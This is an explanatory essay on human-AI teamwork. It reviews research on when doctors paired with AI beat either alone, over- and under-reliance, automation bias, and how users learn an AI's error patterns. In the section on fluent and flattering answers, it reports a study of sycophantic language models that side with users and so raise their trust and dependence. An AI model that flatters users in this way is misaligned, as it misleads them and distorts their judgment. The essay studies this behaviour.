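An average does not explain why one team beats its best member and another does not. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) address this by counting who was right at each step of a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a doctor records her own answer, sees the AI's, and then makes a final decision. Each of the three answers is right (1) or wrong (0), so three digits describe each case. In a case of type 101, for example, the doctor was right, the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept her correct answer.

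The interesting cases are disagreements. Campagner and colleagues define two conditions, where *P* is the share of all cases:

- Human correction: when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is more often wrong than right. In symbols, *P*(101) > *P*(010).
- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is more often wrong than right. In symbols, *P*(011) > *P*(100).

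Their Theorem 1 covers teams that always keep an answer that the person and the AI agree on, so that *P*(001) = *P*(110) = 0. Such a team achieves synergy if and only if both conditions hold. Compared with the AI, the team gains a right answer in each 101 case and loses one in each 010 case, so it beats the AI exactly when 101 cases outnumber 010 cases. Similarly, it beats the person exactly when 011 cases outnumber 100 cases.

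Real doctors do sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. They may be wrong to do so (110) or right (001). Theorem 4 allows for this, and says that a team achieves synergy exactly when both of these hold:

*P*(101) − *P*(010) > *P*(110) − *P*(001)

*P*(011) − *P*(100) > *P*(110) − *P*(001)

The left-hand sides measure how strongly each member corrects the other. The right-hand side is a penalty for abandoning correct shared answers minus the credit for abandoning incorrect ones.

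Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical datasets. In one, radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI. In another, endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips with a real one. The printed counts are below, but for several datasets, including the MRI one, they do not equal the described number of readers times the number of images. For example, 12 radiologists reading 120 scans would make 1,440 decisions, but the MRI counts add up to 1,548.

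| Doctor's first answer | AI | Final decision | Pattern | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 000 | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 001 | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 010 | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | 011 | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 100 | 21 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | 101 | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | 110 | 11 | 173 |
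| right | right | right | 111 | 947 | 6,464 |

On the knee scans, the radiologists were right 76% of the time alone, the AI 80%, and the radiologists with the AI 77%. Algorithmic correction held, since 46 − 21 = 25 is more than the penalty of 11 − 1 = 10, so the team got 15 more decisions right than the radiologists alone. Human correction failed because the radiologists stuck to a wrong answer against a correct AI 238 times, but to a right answer against a wrong AI only 202 times, a difference of 36. With the penalty of 10 added, the team got 46 fewer decisions right than the AI alone.

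The endoscopists were right 77% of the time alone, their AI 73%, and the two together 80%. Human correction was 954 − 251 = 703 and algorithmic correction was 827 − 540 = 287. The penalty was negative (173 − 245 = −72) because the endoscopists abandoned a shared wrong answer more often than a shared right one. Both conditions hold easily, and would still hold if the penalty were zero.

Theorem 4 only restates "more accurate than both" in terms of who corrected whom. A hospital can use it to explain a team's result, but only once it knows the right answers, and can't use it to predict whether a new team will achieve synergy. The knee team's accuracy figures show that it fell short of the AI, and the counts of corrections also show where it lost accuracy.

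### The dominance trap

Only three of the seven teams achieved synergy, and in all three the doctors were more accurate than the AI, though only slightly in one. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and human correction failed each time. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. Campagner and colleagues call it a "dominance trap", in which a clearly superior AI can prevent synergy because the doctors fail to identify the cases where it is wrong. They add that users who rely too much on the AI have fewer chances to correct it.

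The second part of this explanation doesn't fit their own counts very well. In 223 of the knee scan cases, the radiologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of them. In another 284 cases, the radiologist was wrong and the AI was right, but the radiologist switched in only 46. In the other three failures, the doctors kept a right answer against wrong advice about 85% of the time, but gave up a wrong answer for correct advice at most 41% of the time. These doctors relied on the AI too little. If the radiologists had accepted correct advice in about a third of the 284 cases instead of a sixth, and nothing else had changed, they would have beaten the AI.

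The order of work may have contributed. In all seven studies the doctors committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Still, a doctor has a harder job with a more accurate AI than with a less accurate one. When they disagree, the more accurate AI is right more often than she is, so she has to be more selective about when to overrule it.

Teams can also fail because people give up their own right answers too easily. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the question-answering study by Xu and colleagues, 416 people judged 3,957 items, many of which asked whether an AI system had behaved safely or honestly. The majority answer among unassisted people was right on 62.5% of the items, and an AI model, Sonnet, was right on 65.3%. They made different errors, so always choosing the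 right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. This maximum was higher for people paired with either of the two AI models tested than for the two models paired with each other, which is a good reason to involve people even when they are no more accurate.

But with assistance, people were less likely to be right where the AI was wrong, which was what had made them useful. In one version, a second model, Gemini, split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers for people to review. Their overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A researcher who measured only augmentation would have seen a modest success and missed this drop. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the change. Choosing between the finished answers by confidence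 did not help either. Even the rules that did best in hindsight averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

### No free lunch

Suppose the radiologist and the program are both honest about their uncertainty. Each gives a calibrated probability of cancer, and the clinic follows whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proved that neither this rule nor any other fixed rule of its kind guarantees that the team will decide better than its best member.

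The theorem covers yes-or-no questions and any fixed rule that turns the members' calibrated probabilities into a decision. A rule is called reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate member. Even this weak requirement is met only by rules that always follow the same member, except when another member is completely certain. Any other way of combining the probabilities will be less accurate than every member in some setting.

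A made-up example with 200 patients shows how this can happen.

| Patients | Radiologist's probability of cancer | Program's probability of cancer | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 90 | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |

Suppose a radiologist and a program assess the same 200 patients, and both are perfectly calibrated. The radiologist gives 100 patients a 90% chance of cancer, and 90 of them have it. She gives the other 100 a 20% chance, and 20 of them have it. The same is true of the program. Each alone gets 170 cases right. They disagree on 20 patients, none of whom has cancer. If the clinic follows the more confident of the two, it diagnoses cancer in all 20 and gets only 160 cases right. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

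The radiologist's "90%" is accurate across all the patients she gives it to, but it can be far off for the few on whom the program disagrees with her. Calibration describes each member separately, while the team needs to know how the members' errors are related. If the clinic had kept records, it would have noticed that the patients they disagree on never turn out to have cancer, and could have got 180 right.

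Peng and colleagues therefore see two ways to get a guarantee. One is for the members to err independently, as jurors might, but nobody can assume this of a person and an AI. In Shi and colleagues' data, people's errors were clearly correlated with the models' errors. The other is to learn from past cases that include both members' answers and the outcome, as methods for learning to defer do. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that combining the two usually fails. A simple rule may work for a particular clinic, but the clinic has to check that it does.

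The exception for certainty covers cases like Meehl's broken leg, where the doctor knows that the equation is wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest building on this exception by having one member decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. This is safe only if the overriding member is certain, and being 95% sure is not enough. The radiologists in the knee study worked very differently, keeping their own answer in 440 of the 507 cases in which the AI disagreed with them.

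### Is beating the best member the right goal?

The first objection to judging teams this way is that the experiments are unfair to people. The knee scans came from a public dataset, so the radiologists could not ask a patient how she fell. If people are valuable mainly because they know things the AI does not, an experiment that gives both the same image removes most of their advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the arrangements researchers chose to study may not represent those in real use. Their analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help.

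Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, add that participants had little chance to learn. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the studies could explain these results, because no study varied feedback within one experiment.

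This is a fair reason to expect more synergy in practice than in the laboratory, but it isn't evidence that there is more. Clinics have interruptions and time pressure that laboratories leave out, and a hospital can give the AI more context too, by connecting it to the patient's record. Feedback in real work such as breast screening is often slower than in any experiment, and Berger and colleagues note that delayed feedback hinders learning.

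The second objection is to the goal itself. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that synergy is a poor gold standard because it measures only relative accuracy. A person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time achieve synergy if they are right 40% of the time together, but nobody should use that team. If an AI made no errors, synergy would be impossible, even though following the AI would always give the right answer. A team can also beat both members on average while doing worse for one group of patients, exhausting the staff who monitor the AI, or leaving nobody clearly accountable. Synergy may also disappear after a software update.

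They would keep synergy as one piece of evidence that an arrangement is reliable, alongside proper validation, trained users, monitoring and clear responsibility. They would also ask how much time and effort the gain requires, since a tiny improvement may not be worth constant vigilance.

Much of this can go into the score. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the preprint of their first meta-analysis, already called for measures that include time, money and the seriousness of different errors. In the clinic from the opening example, the program makes 8 errors in 100 cases and the pair makes 11. Suppose the program misses two cancers and makes six needless recalls, while the pair misses one cancer and makes ten needless recalls. If the hospital counts a missed cancer as ten needless recalls, the program's errors total 26 and the pair's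 total 20, so the pair is better. (The radiologist alone makes 15 errors, which total at least 24 if she misses any cancers.) But if the hospital also counts the radiologist's time on each case as a tenth of a needless recall, the pair's total rises to 30 and the program is better again. The comparison with the best member remains as useful as before, but the hospital has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error and the radiologist's time.

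Another way to raise the standard is to compare the team with the best answer any member gives on each case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) distinguishes this from the usual comparison with the best member overall, and shows that a team can pass the usual test while ignoring good answers on important cases. Even a team that always chose the best answer would only match the stricter standard. That makes it too strict for deciding whether to buy a program, but it does show how much accuracy a team loses by not using its members' best answers. On the knee scans, the radiologist or the AI was initially right in 95% of decisions, while the team's final answer was right in 77%.

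Legitimacy is harder to score. A patient may want a person to be responsible for her diagnosis, and the law may require it. Where such reasons rule out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues agree that augmentation is a sensible measure. Even then, there is a case for testing the AI alone. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the first meta-analysis, Vaccaro warned that "many organizations may be overestimating the effectiveness of their current systems." A hospital that compares its radiologists only with their own past performance will see an improvement and may not check whether the AI alone would do better. In the knee study, giving the radiologists the final decision led to about three fewer correct answers in every 100 than the AI alone achieved. A hospital might reasonably accept that loss to have a person in charge, but it wouldn't know about the loss without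 testing the AI alone.

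## Why do people rely on AI advice too much or too little?

People rely on AI too much or too little mainly because they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The same doctor may follow bad advice about one patient and dismiss good advice about the next. The radiologists in the knee study relied on AI too little and kept too many of their own wrong answers. The people who reviewed Gemini's work may have relied on it too much and given up too many of their own right answers. Misplaced trust explains some of this, but people also make mistakes when they combine the AI's opinion with their own, and they sometimes skip a check because it isn't worth the time.

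### Misuse, disuse and trust

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse", as when an operator switches off an alarm after too many false alerts. They argued that people's reliance on automation depends on workload, risk and confidence in their own skill as well as on trust.

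In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See write that people may base their trust in a system on its performance (how well it has done so far), its process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) or its purpose (what its designers built it to do). A radiologist might trust the mammogram program because it did well last month. If she also knows its makers designed it for routine screening, she has a reason to trust it less with a patient who has already found a lump.

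On this account, trust can be poorly calibrated, meaning higher or lower than the system's abilities deserve. It can also be too coarse, which Lee and See called low resolution. Suppose the program is right about 95% of images of fatty breast tissue and 75% of images of dense tissue, and the clinic sees equal numbers of both. A radiologist who believes it is right 85% of the time is correct on average, but she will trust it too little on fatty tissue and too much on dense tissue. Telling her to trust the program more would help with fatty tissue but make her overtrust it even more on dense tissue.

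### Following wrong advice

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. Half the doctors had access to the model's unaltered recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

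Three assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The second group's recommendations contained errors in only half the cases, so if these doctors did as well as the first group on the other half, the drop on the flawed cases was about twice as large.

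However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from right advice helping the doctors who received it. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion but would have missed the diagnosis anyway has not given up a correct judgment. Some of the doctors probably did show automation bias, since the written cases gave them evidence to check the advice against, but we can't tell from the scores how many. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists possible causes that include long shifts, diffusion of responsibility and overconfidence in technology, but a 75-minute session with invented patients is not a good test of the effect of long shifts.

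When doctors see an AI's advice also affects how much they rely on it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment became more likely to defer to it. The effect was particularly strong in physicians who saw a language model's explanation first. But forming a judgment first can lead doctors to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one, as may have happened in the knee study.

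### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on under-reliance. In one task, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

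Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seemed to find the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate and could then revise their guess. Everyone saw the same estimate, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. The researchers measured the "weight on advice", which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first guess and the advice. A person who guesses 70 kilos, sees 80 and settles on 75 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the estimate more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

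Differences between the experiments can explain much of the disagreement. Many of Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's had not. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment, and when they had expertise in forecasting. The experts gave less weight to advice, which made them less accurate. In *Who Is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) produced both aversion and appreciation by changing only how they described the human and the algorithmic adviser. Participants' preferences depended on how competent each adviser seemed.

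An article in Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. That figure is a share of studies, so it is weak evidence of how strongly a typical doctor resists advice. The reported aversion is also hard to reconcile with the Pakistani trial. The results may differ because doctors in the trial could read the model's answer before they had one of their own to defend.

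### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

Experiments on aversion show whether people like algorithmic advice, but not whether they use it well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared how professionals used an AI's predictions with how they should have used them. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford and gave a probability for each possible finding. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

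The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. Most of the findings have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In another, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could therefore compare how the same radiologist read the same X-ray with and without the AI.

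On the two broad radiological findings in the main analysis, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%, so they could use relevant information.

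The average includes both gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was nearly certain that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI gave an intermediate probability, and when the radiologist was already confident that the finding was absent. More evidence would not make a person's decisions worse on average if they combined it correctly.

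To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how the radiologists revised their opinions:

log(new odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(*L*)

Here *L* is the strength of the AI's evidence, or how many times more likely its score is if the patient has the condition than if not. For a radiologist who updates correctly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and *L* accounts for what she has already seen. The estimates were 0.88 for *d* and only 0.26 for *b*, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. The formula also fitted best when *L* did not account for what the radiologist had already seen, which means the radiologists treated the AI as an independent second opinion even though both had looked at the same X-ray.

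Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20% (odds of 1:4). The AI then gives a score of 40%. Taken by itself, that score raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, so *L* is 6. If the AI's evidence were entirely new to her, she should multiply her own odds by 6, which gives 60%. With a *b* of 0.26 (and *d* set to 1 for simplicity), she arrives at about 28%. But the AI's score may reflect the shadow she has already taken into account. If the AI usually gives such shadows 60%, a score of 40% is weak evidence against the condition, and she should go slightly below 20%.

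In this example, her low weight on the AI limits the damage from counting the shadow twice. Underweighting alone would not have made the radiologists worse, since moving too little in the right direction is still an improvement. Counting evidence twice, however, can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what this theory predicts and measured how the AI changed the gap between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict.

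| Predicted effect of counting evidence twice | Share of readings | Change in error with AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost cancel out, which fits the lack of an average gain.

The evidence for these two errors is weaker than the evidence that the AI brought no average gain. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and the version of the formula they selected predicts smaller changes than those in the table. However, it predicts the right direction in every row, unlike the versions without double counting. The main results also held when the researchers built the expert standard in several other ways. CheXpert is an older program that gave only probabilities, and a system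 that marked the features behind its predictions might make the overlap easier to notice.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each image for one of the findings, given how the radiologists behaved. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If the cost is high enough, people should be involved in 51% of cases, but mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI. These results support the separate roles that Rajpurkar and Topol recommend for radiology, but they aren't independent evidence, because Rajpurkar co-authored the experiment. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the same way once the AI had taken some of the cases, which Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment gives some reason to doubt.

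### Which radiologists gain?

In the main analysis, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. A hospital would like to know in advance which ones will. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict this using data from 140 of the participants, this time covering 15 findings. The AI's effect ranged from raising one radiologist's average error by 1.3 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, to lowering another's by 1.4 points. Without the AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects could noticeably change how a radiologist compared with colleagues.

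Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and skill did not predict who would gain from AI help. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another, because a radiologist who does badly on some patients by bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without help. When they used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more, but this was a statistical illusion. Other claims that AI helps the weakest most are worth checking for the same mistake.

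The AI's accuracy on a case did matter. When the probability it gave was within 20 points of the expert standard, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points, but only 371 readings were in this group. For AI errors of the same size, a probability that was too high did more harm overall than one that was too low.

Self-knowledge may predict who benefits from AI advice better than skill does. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more, probably because they could better judge when to take the AI's advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk in which Rajpurkar reported that errors fell by 10 percentage points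 when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

Some reliance that looks careless is a sensible way to save effort. Checking an AI's answer is worthwhile only if

*e* × *s* × *C* > *k*

where *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *s* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *C* is the cost of an error and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose an official needs ten minutes to check a draft letter against the file, and would catch 80% of errors. Each error that gets through takes the office five hours to put right. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a check saves 4.8 minutes on average and costs ten, so he should sign without looking. If 5% are wrong, it saves 12 minutes and he should check.

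Over-reliance on AI is often a rational trade-off between costs and benefits, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) found behaviour consistent with this. People solved mazes with an AI's help, and how much they over-relied on it depended on the difficulty of the task, the effort needed to understand the AI's explanation and the money at stake.

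But a choice that is rational for the official can still be bad for others. He saves ten minutes by not checking, but a claimant who wrongly loses her benefit may be unable to pay the rent. If *C* includes her loss, checking may be worthwhile even at a 2% error rate. The official also needs to know the error rate to decide whether to check, and if he never checks, he won't notice when it rises from 2% to 5%. People also find it harder to stay attentive when errors are rare, which is a particular problem for drivers.

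By the same reasoning, some over-reliance can be sensible. A person who always follows a program that is right 95% of the time will repeat all its errors. But if her own judgment is right 85% of the time and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, following the program is still her best policy.

### Fluent, confident and flattering answers

Language models make it harder to know which answers need checking, because a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

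Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI's output cause over-reliance. Participants used an AI assistant to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers tried ten versions of this assistance on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. On these sentences, the AI's verdicts were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unassisted people. Showing the explanation, verdict and confidence led to over-reliance. Showing only search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

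People given a verdict may be tempted to skip the evidence, while a quotation gives them something to check and takes less effort than a search. But as participants gained practice, the quotations stopped helping and the more leading forms of assistance became harmful. The amount of reliance that suits a beginner may be too much for the same person a few weeks later.

Flattery affects how much people like an adviser as well as how much they believe a particular answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed personal conflicts with language models. Those whose model took their side became more convinced that they were right, rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study did not cover medical diagnosis, but a doctor who asks a model about a diagnosis she already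 suspects could face a similar problem. She may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion when it is only repeating her view, and so count the same evidence twice.

### Measuring the two errors

How often doctors follow an AI doesn't measure how well they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Overall, they rejected 30% at first and only 12% by the second year. The drop might mean that they had learned when the AI was right, that the AI had improved, or that they had stopped looking carefully.

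When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. This suggests that radiologists were sometimes wrong to override the AI, but treatment may have dissolved some of the clots before the follow-up scan, and doctors don't rescan every patient.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately. One measure is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and the other is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both can be calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues published for the knee scans and the bowel examinations.

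| Measure | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when they disagreed | 13% | 53% |
| Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 16% | 77% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 91% | 64% |

The endoscopists gave up a right answer in more than a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. But they accepted far more correct advice than the radiologists did, and they were the team that achieved synergy. Each score is of little use without the other, because a doctor who always followed the AI would score 100% on accepting correct advice and 0% on resisting wrong advice.

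To calculate these scores, a hospital has to record each doctor's answer before she sees the AI's, and answering first may change how much she relies on the AI. Because their patients were fictitious, the Pakistani researchers were able to avoid this problem by planting errors in the advice at random and comparing the group that received them with the group that didn't.

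## What must users know about an AI's limits, and what helps them learn it?

Users most need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong. They can learn this by working with it if its errors follow a fairly simple pattern and somebody tells them how their cases turned out. Explanations, confidence scores, forced pauses and training can also help, but each seems to work only under certain conditions and uses up time, money or goodwill.

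### What is worth knowing

A radiologist who is new to the mammogram program could usefully learn five things about it:

- which kinds of image it gets wrong, such as dense tissue or surgical scars
- what information it lacks, such as last year's operation or a lump the patient found herself
- whose images its developers built it on, since a program developed on women over 50 may do worse on a woman of 35
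- what its score means, and whether it is calibrated
- what changed in the last update

She can learn all this without knowing how the program turns pixels into a score. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish knowing how a system works from knowing when it errs. An engineer may understand the program's design and still not know that it does badly on scars. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reaches a similar conclusion from a large online study of people playing a game with an AI partner. Players who won more often estimated the AI's abilities better, and the paper argues that users have to analyse a system's behaviour as well as understand its technology.

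*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a report on a research programme in explainable AI, claims that people who understand how an AI works are often better at working with it. In its user study, though, the knowledge that helped was about when the AI failed. The researchers had altered AIs that fought battles in a game so that each stopped attacking in a particular situation, for example when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked this out knew when to switch the AI off. They could also prevent the failure by using their own units to lure the enemy out of that corner. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that the program makes mistakes when a breast is badly positioned can have the image taken again.

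### Learning where a system fails

A user's mental model is what she believes about how a system behaves. Bansal and colleagues studied one part of it, her beliefs about the AI's "error boundary", which separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. If she places a case on the wrong side of this boundary, she will either follow a wrong answer or reject a right one.

A game about a production line tested how people learn such a boundary. Online workers had to decide whether objects of different shapes, sizes and colours were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing, so it paid to accept only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The workers could not judge the objects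 themselves, so to earn money they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to see that colour didn't matter. Workers as a group earned more when one rule described the errors (say, red squares) than when two did (red squares and small circles). They earned less when the objects had more features to consider.

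The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. If Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, but never on others, workers still learned, though more slowly. But if it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed near half. The pay may explain some of this, because a 15% chance of losing 16 cents meant that accepting one of Marvin's safer answers earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so workers had less reason to learn the difference. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out careless ones, so typical users may learn less well than these results suggest.

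The version that workers could hardly learn is the most realistic. The mammogram program makes errors on both fatty and dense tissue, but more often on dense. The radiologist also waits a year or more for feedback, which Marvin's users got immediately. Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider giving up a little accuracy for errors that people can predict, and the report on explainable AI suggests much the same.

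### When an update breaks what users have learned

A more accurate AI can make the team worse if it makes new errors on cases where users have learned to trust it. Suppose a radiologist has learned that version 1 of a program does badly on images with surgical scars, so she relies on her own reading for those and follows the program on the rest. If the supplier then installs a version 2 that is more accurate overall but makes new errors on images without scars, she may follow it when it is wrong.

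| Kind of image | Number | Version 1 right | Version 2 right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical scar | 200 | 100 | 190 | 170 |
| Dense tissue, no scar | 100 | 95 | 50 | 85 |
| All others | 700 | 665 | 665 | 595 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 905 | 850 |

With version 1, the team gets 930 images right: 170 scar images that she reads herself and 760 others on which she follows the program. Version 2 alone gets 905 right, compared with 860 for version 1. But if she still reads the scar images herself and follows the program on the rest, the team gets only 170 + 50 + 665 = 885 right, fewer than before and fewer than version 2 alone. If she learned the new boundary, and followed the program on scars but not on dense tissue, the team would get 940 right.

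Research on this problem borrows the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where a new version must keep working with everything built around the old one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) applies it to the expectations users build up over many interactions. One measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. According to Bansal and colleagues, related experiments confirmed that a more accurate but incompatible update can hurt the team's performance.

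In the example, version 2 fails on at least 45 of the 860 images that version 1 got right, so its compatibility is at most about 95%. Those 45 images account for the team's whole loss, even though 95% sounds reassuring. The number of new errors matters less than whether they occur where the user has stopped checking.

Developers can train the new version with an extra penalty for failing where the old one succeeded, although this may sacrifice some of the accuracy that justified the update. Telling the radiologist about the new failures is easier. The hospital could run both versions on old images with known outcomes, list the ones where only the new version fails, and see what they have in common. If a supplier replaces a language model every few months, someone would have to repeat this comparison each time.

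### Explanations

Many designers have hoped that users would spot an AI's errors if it explained its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), another study led by Bansal, tested this with an AI about as accurate as its users, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other. About 100 online workers per group judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative. They learned after each review whether they were right, and they earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

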